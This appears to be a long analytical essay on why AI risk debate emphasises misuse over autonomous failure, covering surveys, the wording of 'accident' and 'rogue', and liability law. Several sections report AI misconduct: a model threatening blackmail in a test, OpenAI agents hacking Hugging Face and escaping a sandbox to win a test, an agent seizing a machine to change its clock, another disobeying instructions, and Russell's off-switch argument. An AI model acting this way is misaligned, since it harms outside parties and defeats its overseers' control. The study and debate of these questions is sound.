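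Research on dread suggests that people should emphasise loss of control rather than misuse. Since the 1970s Paul Slovic and other psychologists have asked people to rate large numbers of hazards to find which features make a hazard seem risky. People tend to dread hazards that seem uncontrollable, involuntary and potentially catastrophic, which is why nuclear power alarms them more than its record of deaths would suggest. An AI system that nobody can switch off has all three features, whereas a fraudulent phone call has few of them. Brauner and colleagues used Slovic's general approach but did not measure dread. In their survey criminal misuse still scored higher for risk than runaway AI, so if dread affected the ratings, its effect was not strong enough to put runaway AI first.

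### AI looks like a tool

People who think of AI as a tool may hear about an AI harm and look for the person who used the system, just as they would blame the person who broke a window with a hammer. If so, describing AI as something that acts by itself should make them blame the user less and worry more about losing control of AI.

Hou, Hao and colleagues tested this on 718 Americans with no background in computer science (*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, 2026). Participants read articles about either language models or recommendation systems, such as the software that suggests films on Netflix. One version described the system as an actor, for example a "smart engine" that influences what people buy, while the other described it as something companies use to influence people. Before and after reading, participants ranked the user, the developer and the AI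 system by responsibility for various harms. They also said how far they agreed with statements about humans losing control.

The wording made little or no difference. Hou and colleagues used Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit two hypotheses, here that the wording matters and that it doesn't. When they combined the data for the two technologies, the evidence favoured no effect on 12 of 13 measures, including responsibility and loss of control. For language models alone, the results were inconclusive on loss of control and on the responsibility of users and of the AI system. The experiment covered only one reading session, so years of exposure to such language could still have an effect.

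Another 97 people read three articles about the dangers of AI, including one about an experiment in which Anthropic's Claude threatened to blackmail an executive. They became more negative about AI's effect on society, but their ranking of users' and developers' responsibility changed little or not at all.

We would expect this if people firmly regard AI as a tool. But people may also think that an AI system can act by itself and that its maker is responsible for what it does, as an owner is for a dog. The tool view also explains only why people look for a responsible human. That person could be a careless engineer, in which case the harm would be an autonomous failure with a human decision behind it, not misuse. We need another explanation, such as the wish to blame that Ames and Fiske describe, for why people conclude that the responsible person intended the harm.

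### Security institutions deal with adversaries

Officials may emphasise the AI dangers that their institutions already know how to handle, and journalists who rely on those officials may do the same. Police look for suspects, intelligence agencies watch hostile states, and export controls keep technology away from particular buyers, all of which require an adversary. A detective can investigate a gang that uses AI to rob pensioners, but has no obvious suspect when a hospital's AI agent merges two patients' records.

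If this is right, interior ministries and police forces probably discuss misuse more than aviation and medicines regulators do, because those regulators spend much of their time on accidents. Public debate probably also focuses more on misuse in countries where security agencies lead on AI policy.

These predictions are reasonable, but the explanation is still conjecture. The closest support is Ames and Fiske's comment that policymakers sometimes spend too much on preventing murders and terrorist attacks compared with problems such as malnutrition. This is an interpretation they did not test, and they attribute the imbalance partly to public psychology. The institutions could be as much a result of the emphasis on adversaries as a cause of it, since voters who fear criminals demand more police.

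The habits of security agencies have not kept loss of control out of legislation. California, New York and the European Union all included it in their recent rules for advanced models, which is evidence against a strong version of the explanation.

### Help to an attacker is easier to test

A developer can check fairly easily whether a model can help an attacker. The developer gives the model a hacking task and checks whether it retrieves a hidden string. If the model succeeds in 80 of 100 attempts, the developer knows the true success rate to within about eight percentage points.

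A tendency to fail is much harder to measure, because the failure may be rare. If an agent damages its user's files in one run out of 1,000, the developer needs about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the damage even once. If the rate is one in 100,000, the developer needs about 300,000. Those runs also have to resemble ordinary use, and someone has to recognise the damage.

Clear results are easier to publish, write into company rules and report in newspapers. Debate may therefore focus on the danger from attackers partly because developers can measure that danger. Legislation may face a similar problem, since New York dropped its provision on models that act without a user's request after Governor Hochul objected that the bill was too vague.

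This explanation fits experts and regulators better than the general public. Most news about misuse concerns everyday abuses such as deepfakes, scams and political propaganda, which journalists can report without laboratory tests. A hacking test also measures what a model could do by itself, so its results don't have to be reported as a risk from criminals. Rare failures are hard to measure, but the idea that this influences public debate is conjecture. If the explanation is correct, the emphasis on misuse should weaken as tests of how models behave, such as how often they cheat, become more common.

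### Different groups gain from different framings

A company may prefer to talk about misuse because a criminal user takes some of the blame. A government that wants to restrict exports benefits from describing a hostile buyer. Campaigners may focus on misuse because they need a message that persuades people. These motives are easy to imagine, so the useful evidence is what each group says.

The evidence on whether companies try to shift attention to criminals is mixed. In documents for investors, American firms mentioned the risk of system failures somewhat more often than the risk of fraud, which is the opposite of what we would expect if they were. But companies write those documents under legal pressure, and might emphasise different risks in a speech.

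Some critics accuse AI companies of nearly the opposite tactic, talking about human extinction so that people ignore the harm their products already do. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions this. One argument for the accusation is that extinction talk creates hype and investment, but the paper offers a simpler explanation: ChatGPT attracted the investment, and the rapid development that followed made people worry about extinction. The paper also notes that companies have recently expressed strong concern about immediate harms that could damage their brands. But it accepts that executives who resist regulation while promoting self-regulation could distract from those harms.

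Talking about one danger also need not make people forget another. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) showed people headlines about catastrophic risks, immediate harms or benefits of AI. Their three experiments had 10,800 participants, according to the abstract quoted in *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*. Headlines about catastrophic risks made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms, which worried them much more throughout.

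If the same is true in the other direction, companies could not easily make people forget autonomous failure by talking about misuse. But newspapers and ministries have a more limited capacity for attention than individuals have for worry. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that Hoes and Gilardi's result does not settle whether influential warnings affect funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

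Campaigners have openly tested which messages work, and the most effective ones have mostly been about neither misuse nor loss of control. Trippenbach and colleagues tested several themes on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the greatest potential to mobilise them, and messages about existential risk had the least in every demographic group.

Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) draws on focus groups that the polling firm held with conservative and liberal men and women shortly after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack. It recommends that advocates of safety rules begin with current problems such as jobs, data centres and harm to children, then present the Hugging Face attack as an emerging problem, move on to future dangers, and finish with what governments could do. Among the future dangers, it puts people who use AI to cause a catastrophe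 or gain power before AI that threatens humans "all-by-itself".

This order puts misuse ahead of runaway AI among the future dangers, but it puts a real autonomous failure ahead of both. A campaigner who followed it would make debate less focused on misuse. So these groups have reasons to choose one framing over another, but the idea that their choices produced the emphasis in the news is conjecture.

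### Runaway machines sound like science fiction

People may dismiss warnings about AI acting by itself because such warnings remind them of *The Terminator*. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that films lead audiences to associate AI takeover with superhero villains rather than serious policy. But films may instead make people fear runaway AI more by giving them a vivid picture of it, which would draw debate away from misuse.

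Charli Carpenter and Kevin Young, political scientists at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, describe in Good Authority an experiment testing whether films influence opinions about autonomous weapons. They asked 1,000 Americans which popular films and series they had seen, including several with killer robots. Half answered this question before giving their views on the weapons and half afterwards, so only the first group had been reminded of the films when they gave their views. The researchers also varied whether they called the weapons "killer robots".

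Neither the reminder nor the label changed opinions overall. People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons, especially if they received the reminder first. In an earlier survey, Carpenter also found that the phrase "killer robots" did not affect support for a campaign to ban them, though it did seem to affect media coverage of the campaign.

The science fiction fans' reaction supports the idea that films make a danger vivid, but the fans are a small part of the population. Nothing in the results suggests that people dismiss a danger because it resembles a film. Still, armies choose to deploy autonomous weapons, so opinions about them may be weak evidence of how people view AI that escapes its makers' control.

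In three experiments reported in *It's the End of the World and They Know It* (2018), dystopian stories made people more willing to justify radical political action, including violence. The stories did not reduce political trust, although many people had expected them to. The experiments did not concern AI, but they show that a story's effect can differ from what its critics assume.

Evidence about runaway AI suggests that many people take the idea seriously when they hear about it. The catastrophic headlines in Hoes and Gilardi's study increased concern, as did a March 2026 talk and debate at Harvard University about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of 89 people before and after the event. Among those who knew little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate of the chance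 that AI would cause human extinction or severe disempowerment, and none lowered it. Among self-described experts, 20% lowered their estimate and none raised it.

The audience had chosen to attend, there was no comparison group, and Soares co-wrote the book, so we can't infer from the result how an average newspaper reader would react. It does show that talk of runaway AI can persuade newcomers instead of putting them off.

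Trippenbach and colleagues mainly attribute the poor performance of existential risk in their message test to causes other than science fiction: people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and respond less to dangers they have never experienced. They also cite polls in which about 60% of people say they are concerned about losing control of AI, so most people do not seem to regard the idea as a joke.

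Officials may react differently. A civil servant who privately takes loss of control seriously might still avoid raising it in a meeting for fear of ridicule. The experiments on the general public can't rule this out, and some advocates have worried most about this situation.

### The argument over the word "accident"

In 2017 one advocate urged people who work on AI safety to say "AI accidents" instead of "AI risk". The advocate argued that "AI risk" makes newcomers think of malicious machines, whereas an accident plainly involves no malice. The new term also placed familiar and extreme cases on one scale, from a self-driving car crashing, to a household robot cooking the cat because its owner told it to cook something for dinner, to a very powerful system destroying the world in pursuit of a badly chosen goal. Someone who doubts the last case can still agree that the first two need preventing.

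The advocate was also thinking of government departments, where a junior official might hesitate to mention human extinction. If accidents were on the agenda, that would include very large ones, so the official would not have to introduce the subject.

Other advocates raised several objections:

- "Accident" suggests a robot bumping into furniture, so it fails to convey the possible scale of the disaster.
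- An accident is a departure from normal operation, but a misaligned system may do harm by operating exactly as its designers specified.
- Researchers might agree to prevent "accidents" while thinking only of car crashes, so the apparent agreement would be empty.
- Funding for preventing AI accidents might go to ordinary robotics, much as chemists relabelled their work when money became available for nanotechnology.

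A later post, *Proposal*, recommended calling misalignment a type of "accident risk", mainly to distinguish it from misuse. In an invented conversation, Bob tells Alice that he worries about existential risk from AI, and she assumes that he means misuse. He explains that the AI would kill everyone by itself, and then that its creators would not have intended this, but she still can't tell what kind of danger he means. In a second version, Bob says "accident risk", and Alice immediately thinks of car crashes and industrial accidents. The post estimates that the new wording would raise the chance that she looks further into the subject from about 10% to 30%, but these numbers are guesses.

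One reader replied that "accident" implies a safe default from which things occasionally go wrong, whereas disaster may be the default with advanced AI, but still thought the word was a good way to reach the public. Another thought war was a better comparison, because the frightening part is an opponent that acts on its own aims. In a related discussion, critics added that a harm developers foresee and accept is not an accident. Some suggested "recklessness" instead, but others replied that developers who did not feel reckless would assume the warning was not about them.

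An advocate in that discussion reported that newcomers often keep assuming he means deliberate misuse, even after repeated corrections. This suggests a subtler version of the science fiction explanation. Listeners may hear a strange claim and replace it with a familiar one that worries them, rather than dismiss it. It would also fit the view of AI as a tool. But the reports come from people who want the public to worry about misalignment, and the conversations they describe are about extinction, not deleted files or wrong diagnoses.

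The experiments on "killer robots" and on human-like descriptions of AI suggest that advocates may overestimate how much a label influences people. However, those experiments measured attitudes, and this argument is about whether listeners understand which danger the speaker means. A direct test would describe the same scenario as an "existential risk" to some people and an "accident risk" to others, then ask both groups whether anyone in the scenario had wanted the harm.

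### Which explanations have the best support?

The table ranks the explanations by how well the evidence supports each as a cause of the emphasis on misuse. The order of the three conjectures is a judgement call because they have such similar support.

| Rank | Explanation | Does the evidence concern AI? | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Misuse has visible victims | Yes | Moderately supported by surveys and search data |
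| 2 | Intended harm seems worse | No | Well supported in general, but not tested on AI |
| 3 | AI looks like a tool | Yes | Weakly supported, and doesn't explain the focus on malice |
| 4 | Help to an attacker is easier to test | Partly | Conjecture, more plausible for experts than for the public |
| 5 | Security institutions deal with adversaries | No | Conjecture |
| 6 | Groups gain from a framing | Yes | Conjecture; the known incentives point in several directions |
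| 7 | Runaway AI sounds like science fiction | Partly | Most experiments count against it for the public; untested for officials |

The two leading explanations are that visible harm draws attention and that intentional harm does. They are compatible, and both apply to fraud, which has a victim readers can see and a culprit they can blame. They lead to different predictions about the agent incidents of 2026, which were highly visible but had no malicious user. If visibility matters most, coverage of autonomous failures should have grown for as long as such incidents continued. If intent matters most, journalists should have lost interest in them sooner than in frauds of similar size, or looked for someone to accuse of intending the harm.

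## Who is responsible when no user meant harm?

When an AI system causes harm that nobody wanted, the victim usually seeks compensation from the company that built or ran it. The victim has to show that the company was careless under negligence law, but only that the product was defective under strict product liability, which may not cover a model still in testing. The lawsuits over the agent incidents of 2026 are too recent to have settled much, and public debate has largely been about which words to use. "Misuse" implies that the user is at fault, "accident" implies bad luck or a fault by the maker, and "rogue" implies that the machine is at fault.

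When Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI over their son's suicide, the company responded in court in November 2025 that his "misuse" of ChatGPT had caused or contributed to the harm. Lawyers use the word for any use that a product's maker did not intend or allow, so it includes many people who meant no harm.

### Does "accident" excuse developers?

In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, AI researcher Krueger (2023) objects mainly to treating the two words as the only options, which leaves no place for negligence. Krueger was writing about risks to humanity's survival and expects companies to release dangerous systems negligently unless regulation stops them. Krueger argues that "accident" absolves developers who should have known better, and that neither good intentions nor failing to predict exactly what would go wrong excuses them. "Misuse" does not fit either, because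 almost nobody wants to destroy the world, though most people are selfish enough to accept some risk of it for a large personal gain.

Rohin Shah, lead author of Google DeepMind's safety plan, replied that people often blame companies for accidents. He gave the example of the Boeing 737 MAX. Two of these planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after flight-control software acted on faulty sensor data and pushed their noses down. People call the crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. Shah thought that Krueger's preferred word, "structural", excuses companies more, because it suggests that no particular person or organisation did wrong.

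Krueger called this a good point but saw a drawback in blaming only the developer. People may conclude that developers just need to be more careful, and overlook the competition that pushes them to be less careful.

Other readers disagreed about how much blame the word "accident" removes. Olivier Coutu pointed out that road-safety specialists are giving up the word because it suggests nobody is at fault. Steven Byrnes, another safety researcher, answered that President Carter's commission on the Three Mile Island nuclear accident used the word in its name and still assigned plenty of blame. Both accepted that a child who calls breaking a vase an accident is at least asking for less blame.

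Shah's example shows that the word doesn't protect a company once investigators establish what it did. Krueger's worry is more plausible in the first days after an incident, when outsiders know only that something went wrong and that nobody wanted it.

### Had the agents gone "rogue"?

The attack on Hugging Face led to a similar argument about the word "rogue". Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor at the University of Surrey, told Scientific American that the agent had not gone rogue, because it had carried out the task OpenAI gave it, though by cheating. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, thought the word was fair if it meant behaviour far beyond what OpenAI intended, rather than malice. He added that hacking another company was clearly an unacceptable way to complete the task.

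Woodward is right that the agents did not rebel. They were trying to score well on a test OpenAI had set. But "it did what it was asked" leaves out the limits on the task, and some of the agents reasoned that Hugging Face was outside those limits. Hobbhahn's description fits the evidence better, though many readers will understand "rogue" more broadly than he does.

In *There are no "rogue" AI agents*, the journalist Eoin Higgins (2026) objects to the word "rogue" for a different reason, arguing that it lets companies avoid their responsibility to control their products. He was writing mainly about later reports that OpenAI's agents had hacked government databases while collecting information. He says "rogue" implies that an agent independently did something prohibited, and he saw no sign that OpenAI had prohibited hacking. He suspects that the company wanted to see whether the agents would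 try it.

Higgins is right that a company chooses its agents' permissions and remains responsible for that choice. His suspicion about OpenAI's motive is a guess, though, and his claim that agents never act against instructions is too broad. OpenAI meant the agents in the Hugging Face test to work without internet access, and an Anthropic agent submitted a government form after being explicitly told not to. His argument doesn't need that claim anyway, since a company can be responsible for an agent that disobeys, just as a dog's owner may have to pay for damage the dog does against orders.

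Some officials use the word "rogue" and still pursue the company. In August 2026, Alabama's attorney general, Steve Marshall, warned of "rogue AI" while ordering OpenAI to hand over documents, according to his office's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). He also called the attack an "AI lab leak", which suggests that the laboratory is responsible.

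### Whom people blame in experiments

In *Blaming Humans and Machines*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2023) tested more directly whether people blame the machine instead of the humans behind it. They ran three studies with 1,153 participants in total. The more unfair or harmful participants considered an outcome, the more they blamed the system's designers and users. These judgements had little or no effect on how much they blamed the AI system, which depended mainly on whether they thought blaming a machine was a suitable response at all. Whether the system could explain its decisions made no difference to how much they blamed the designers, the users or the system.

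*Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (2021), an earlier paper by the same three researchers, compared AI systems with people doing the same job. In two experiments with 200 participants each, people read about bail decisions. They blamed the AI system about as much as a human for the same decision, but they assigned more responsibility to humans in other senses, such as having a duty to get future decisions right.

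Other research gives more support to Higgins's worry. Bigman and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage Than Human Discrimination*, asked more than 3,900 people in the United States, Canada and Norway about sex discrimination in hiring. Participants were less outraged when an algorithm discriminated than when a person did, and less inclined to hold the company responsible. The main reason was that they did not think an algorithm could be prejudiced. This fits the finding that people judge intended harm as worse, and suggests that a company may escape some anger by having a machine make the decision.

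In these studies, researchers changed who or what made the decision, or asked people to divide the blame, but they did not change the wording used to describe the decision-maker. The closest test of wording is an experiment by Hou and colleagues, where describing AI as an actor rather than a tool made little or no difference to whom people held responsible. "Rogue" is a stronger word than any in that experiment, so it might have a larger effect. But the belief that the word lets companies avoid blame is so far mostly an assumption.

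### Negligence and strict product liability

In a negligence case, the victim must normally show that the defendant owed her a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused damage that the law compensates. She does not have to show that anyone intended the damage. The California Senate Judiciary Committee summarises the state's rule as responsibility for injuries caused by a "want of ordinary care or skill".

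American judges sometimes decide what care is reasonable by comparing the cost of a precaution with the harm they expect it to prevent. The test comes from a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour. Suppose a company can monitor a hacking test for $50,000. Without monitoring, there is a 2% chance that an AI agent escapes and does $10 million of damage, an expected loss of $200,000. With monitoring, the chance falls to 0.5% and the expected loss to $50,000. Spending $50,000 would save outsiders $150,000 on average, so skipping the monitoring looks negligent.

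If the company pays for the monitor and an agent escapes anyway, the company may have taken all reasonable care. The victim would then get nothing under negligence law, despite the same $10 million of damage. Under strict liability the company would still have to pay, so it would also have a reason to consider whether the test is worth running at all.

Strict product liability applies when a defect in a product causes injury or damage. The victim does not have to prove carelessness, but many American courts decide whether a design is defective by asking whether a safer one was practical, which is close to asking whether the maker took reasonable care.

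Courts also have to decide whether an AI system is a product or a service. George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026) discusses this question through *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, which a mother brought after her 14-year-old son's suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let her product claims proceed where they concerned defects in the chatbot app rather than the ideas expressed in its conversations. This early ruling did not decide whether the company was liable.

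### A chatbot's false advice

The best-known decided case about harm that no user intended involved a few hundred dollars. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. The site's chatbot said that bereaved relatives could claim a reduced fare within 90 days of buying a ticket, even if they had already travelled. But the airline did not give the reduction after travel, as stated on another page of the site that the chatbot's answer linked to.

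Moffatt bought tickets at the normal price, flew, and applied for the refund, but Air Canada refused. After Moffatt sent a screenshot of the conversation, an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", and the airline offered a $200 coupon. Moffatt turned it down and took the claim to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small disputes online.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the tribunal member Christopher Rivers treated the claim as negligent misrepresentation, a form of negligence that concerns false or misleading statements. He worked through it in steps:

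1. Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care, because it was selling a service to a customer.
2. The chatbot's statement was misleading.
3. The airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate.
4. Moffatt reasonably relied on the answer. Customers have no reason to know that one part of a company's website is right and another wrong.
5. Moffatt lost money as a result, by paying more than the bereavement fare.

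Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of the website, and ordered Air Canada to pay Moffatt 812.02 Canadian dollars, including $650.88 in damages.

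The decision does not bind other courts, and Air Canada offered little evidence in its defence. But the reasoning would apply to many ordinary errors. Rivers did not need to know how the chatbot worked or why it was wrong, and it did not matter that everyone involved had meant well.

### When an agent damages a stranger's system

A stranger's claim is harder because she hasn't bought anything from the developer or relied on anything it told her. Suppose a company tests an agent's hacking skill on a network that should be closed but isn't. The agent breaks into a florist's server and deletes a month of orders, which costs her $40,000.

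If the florist sued for negligence, she would argue that anyone who tests a hacking agent can foresee damage to outsiders if it escapes. Her case would be strong if the company had missed earlier escapes or left a monitor switched off, as OpenAI had before the Hugging Face attack. She would also have to show that proper care would have prevented the damage, for example, that the monitor would have raised an alarm in time.

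OpenAI might reply that it tested its agent the same way everyone else does. Joshua Saxe, who used to work on AI cybersecurity at Meta, told Scientific American that OpenAI's testing was "totally normal". Stephen Casper of Harvard argued that monitoring an agent's whole sequence of actions should be standard, and was surprised that OpenAI had only just added it. Common practice is relevant evidence, but it doesn't settle whether a company is responsible. In a 1932 case, an American court held tugboat owners responsible for losing barges in a storm because their tugs lacked working radios, even though few tugs carried them.

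In California, the company could not simply blame the agent. *California Civil Code section 1714.46*, in force since January 2026, stops anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that it "autonomously caused the harm". The University of San Diego (2025), in a letter supporting the bill, said that even the bill's opponents agreed this should be the law. A company may still argue that it did not cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that someone else was partly at fault. If an outside firm had left the network open, as may have happened in Anthropic's tests, the two companies could dispute their shares of the fault.

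The florist might also prove carelessness and still recover little. Negligence law often excludes purely financial losses, and courts have disagreed about whether deleted data counts as damaged property.

Strict product liability would probably not help her. It lets bystanders sue over a defective product, such as a car whose brakes fail, but this company had not sold or released its agent. A better fit is an older rule that makes anyone who carries out an especially dangerous activity, such as blasting with explosives, pay for the resulting damage even if they took every reasonable precaution. Some legal scholars want courts to treat the development of the most dangerous AI systems the same way. That would extend the rule considerably, and a judge might hesitate to apply it to tests that have rarely done serious damage.

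### The new European rules

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. It counts software, including AI systems, as a product, but exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. Victims do not have to prove fault. They can claim for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data not used for professional purposes. Companies cannot claim.

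| Case | Would the directive cover it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A coding agent on sale deletes a family's photographs | Yes, if a defect caused the loss | The data is private |
| A coding agent on sale deletes a customer's business database, as Replit's did | No | The data is professional |
| A chatbot's bad advice leads a man to poison himself | Unclear | Injury counts, but the directive does not treat information itself as a product |
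| An unreleased model escapes a test and wipes a stranger's home computer | Probably not | The developer never put the model on the market |

The directive helps victims of AI failures most by making their cases easier to prove. A court can order a company to disclose what it knows, and can presume a defect if the company refuses. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can also presume a defect, or its link to the damage, once the victim shows that the defect or link is likely. Without these rules, a man whose photographs have disappeared would have to explain the inner workings of a model that even its maker doesn't fully understand.

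The florist would get nothing under the directive, so she would have to rely on her country's negligence law. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make negligence claims over AI easier to prove, but dropped it in 2025.

### Lawsuits over the 2026 incidents

American states began by demanding documents. *AG Marshall joins 15-state demand for OpenAI records* (Knowles, 2026) reports that 15 Republican attorneys general wrote to OpenAI on 3 August about the Hugging Face attack. They told it to keep its records and to stop such tests until it could show that it could contain the models. Three weeks later, Alabama used consumer protection law to order OpenAI to produce documents.

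Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a non-profit, sued OpenAI on 29 September. LASST accuses OpenAI of breaking California's computer crime law and wants a court order to prevent further break-ins (Lotz, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, 2026). It does not ask for damages (Bot Mutiny, *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach*, 2026). OpenAI calls the case "completely without merit".

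The first of the case's two difficult points is knowledge. The computer crime law punishes someone who "knowingly" enters a system without permission, which suits a human hacker better than a company whose test went wrong. LASST alleges that the agents acted knowingly, and that OpenAI's staff caused the break-in with actual knowledge or in "willful blindness". Section 1714.46 stops OpenAI from blaming its agents' autonomy, but it doesn't establish what OpenAI knew.

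LASST also has to show that the attack injured LASST itself. It relies on the dozens of hours its staff spent briefing regulators and the public. California's Supreme Court accepted diverted staff time as an injury in a 2023 case, so the argument might succeed. But Hugging Face would be a more natural plaintiff, and LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, has said his group sued because Hugging Face wasn't taking action.

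California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. He does not have to show a private injury. In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Bonta dismisses talk of "rogue" systems as science fiction and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". He alleges that OpenAI knew the models were dangerous but tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight, while assuring the public that it kept them under strict control. OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

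Bonta alleges public nuisance (unreasonable interference with rights the public shares) and unfair competition (which includes misleading the public). The second claim depends on what OpenAI told people about its tests, so he could win it without proving exactly why the agents attacked.

According to Stanciuc (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*, OpenAI replied that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major laboratory faces. That may be a fair complaint about whom the state chose to sue, but it could hurt OpenAI's defence, because OpenAI could have foreseen a problem that every laboratory faces.

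The state wants a court order, the return of improper gains, and fines of $2,500 per violation. If each of 80 losses of control were one violation, the fines would total $200,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. But California courts have sometimes counted violations by the number of people a company misled. Counted that way, a million misled users would mean fines of up to $2.5 billion, so OpenAI's public assurances could cost it far more than the break-ins.

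## Is it right to put misuse first?

Developers have often put misuse first in practice. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) says that the company's safety framework had so far come into force mainly because of high-stakes human misuse. For everyday harm, the recorded numbers are too close and too uncertain to justify putting misuse first. For catastrophes, the answer depends on whether failures get worse as AI systems become more capable, whether people can recover from them, and whether attackers or errors reach catastrophic scale first. Misuse may well reach that scale first in biology, and autonomous failure may well do so in hacking.

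### Attackers choose their targets

Errors occur wherever a system happens to be weak, but an attacker looks for the weakness that will do the most damage. Suppose a hospital's AI agent can take 10,000 different actions, ten of which would be disastrous. If it sometimes takes a wrong action at random, one mistake in 1,000 will be disastrous. An attacker who takes over the agent will choose one of the ten. If engineers block nine of them, disastrous errors become 90% rarer, but the attacker can still use the tenth.

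Attackers also adapt. A gang that finds one route closed will try another, whereas a repaired fault usually stays repaired.

This contrast is weaker for agents that learn by trial and error, because they can learn during training to disguise a shortcut once developers start catching the crude version. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face also kept looking for new routes for days. But the damage they did was a side effect of trying to score well. A terrorist with the same ability and access should be more dangerous, because he would be trying to cause damage.

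People who put misuse first also point out that it is already common. Li and colleagues found malicious use in 40% of generative-AI incidents and a system fault in about 24%. Among AI agents, however, attacks caused almost the same share of the recorded harm as failures without an adversary.

Extra effort can also do more good on a smaller problem. Suppose AI-assisted fraud costs a country $1 billion a year and failures of AI agents cost it $100 million. Banks and police already work on fraud, so another $1 million might prevent only $2 million in fraud losses. If hardly anyone is working on the failures, the same money might prevent $5 million in losses from them. These figures are invented, and nobody seems to have measured the real ones.

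### AI as a designed tool

Some researchers think AI systems have no desires of their own, so any malice has to come from people. The view's best-known defender is Yann LeCun, a machine learning pioneer and for many years Meta's chief AI scientist. In a 2019 essay for Scientific American, LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate. They said animals want to survive and dominate because evolution favoured those that did, but engineers have no reason to build such drives into AI systems.

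Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, replied in an online debate that a machine doesn't need a survival instinct to resist being switched off. He imagined a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. Suppose the reward is 1, and there is a chance *p* that a person will switch the robot off before it delivers the coffee. The robot's average reward is 1 − *p* if it leaves the person alone and 1 if it presses a button that disables the person, so it will press the button however small *p* is.

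LeCun answered that only a very foolish designer would give a powerful machine such a goal without safeguards. Designers could penalise the machine for harming people, and add penalties whenever they saw unforeseen bad behaviour. If the penalty for pressing the button is *k*, the robot's reward for pressing it is 1 − *k*, so it leaves the person alone if *k* is larger than *p*.

LeCun's solution works only if the designers think of the button. Otherwise, *k* is zero and the robot presses it. This is roughly what happened when OpenAI told an agent to publish a post with a particular time on it, and the agent took full control of the machine to change the clock.

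Russell therefore prefers machines that are uncertain about what people want. Suppose a robot estimates that its plan has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to its owner and a 40% chance of being worth -10. Acting immediately is worth 2 on average. If the robot lets her decide, and she knows whether the plan is good, the average rises to 6, because she stops the plan when it would hurt her. This gives the robot a reason to let her stop it. But the reason disappears if the robot becomes certain that its plan is good, and it weakens if the owner often judges badly.

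A newer version of the tool view is that language models only predict the next piece of text, so a model that imitates a helpful assistant will behave like one. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* argues that this was truer of early chatbots. Developers now also train models to complete tasks. This training can give models goals related to success, as well as habits that no engineer chose. For example, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 silently used a calculator to add 1 and 1 during about 5% of unrelated queries, apparently because training had somehow rewarded calculator use.

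The calculator habit was harmless, but it exposes a gap in the argument from design. Developers shape a model's behaviour only indirectly, by designing its training process. LeCun could answer that language models are the wrong route to human-level AI, as he has long maintained, and that the systems he wants to build would have explicit goals and safeguards. Nobody can test that answer properly until such systems exist.

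Even if LeCun is right, it doesn't follow that misuse should come first, because he considers the risks from AI-assisted bioweapons and persuasion overstated, along with the risk of a rogue superintelligence. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) reconstructs his argument from a podcast interview. He expects personal AI assistants to block manipulative messages as spam filters block junk mail, and defenders to find countermeasures to each new kind of attack.

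### Failures that people notice and repair

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University are also sceptical about catastrophic misalignment, for a different reason. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* compares AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to change how people work. They argue that organisations adopt new technology especially slowly where mistakes are dangerous. So, in their view, an AI system that followed instructions in an absurdly literal way would fail in unimportant jobs first, and nobody would then trust it with an important one.

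Narayanan and Kapoor don't think developers should rely mainly on models to refuse harmful requests. A request for a persuasive e-mail doesn't show whether the e-mail is for marketing or fraud. They would put most defences where the attack arrives, for example in the recipient's e-mail filter. They also think that if AI is a normal technology, structural harms such as inequality and concentrated power matter more than catastrophes from misuse or misalignment.

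Some of the recent incidents fit their account. Replit changed its product after its agent deleted a live database, and OpenAI found ways to make its models much less likely to attack outside systems.

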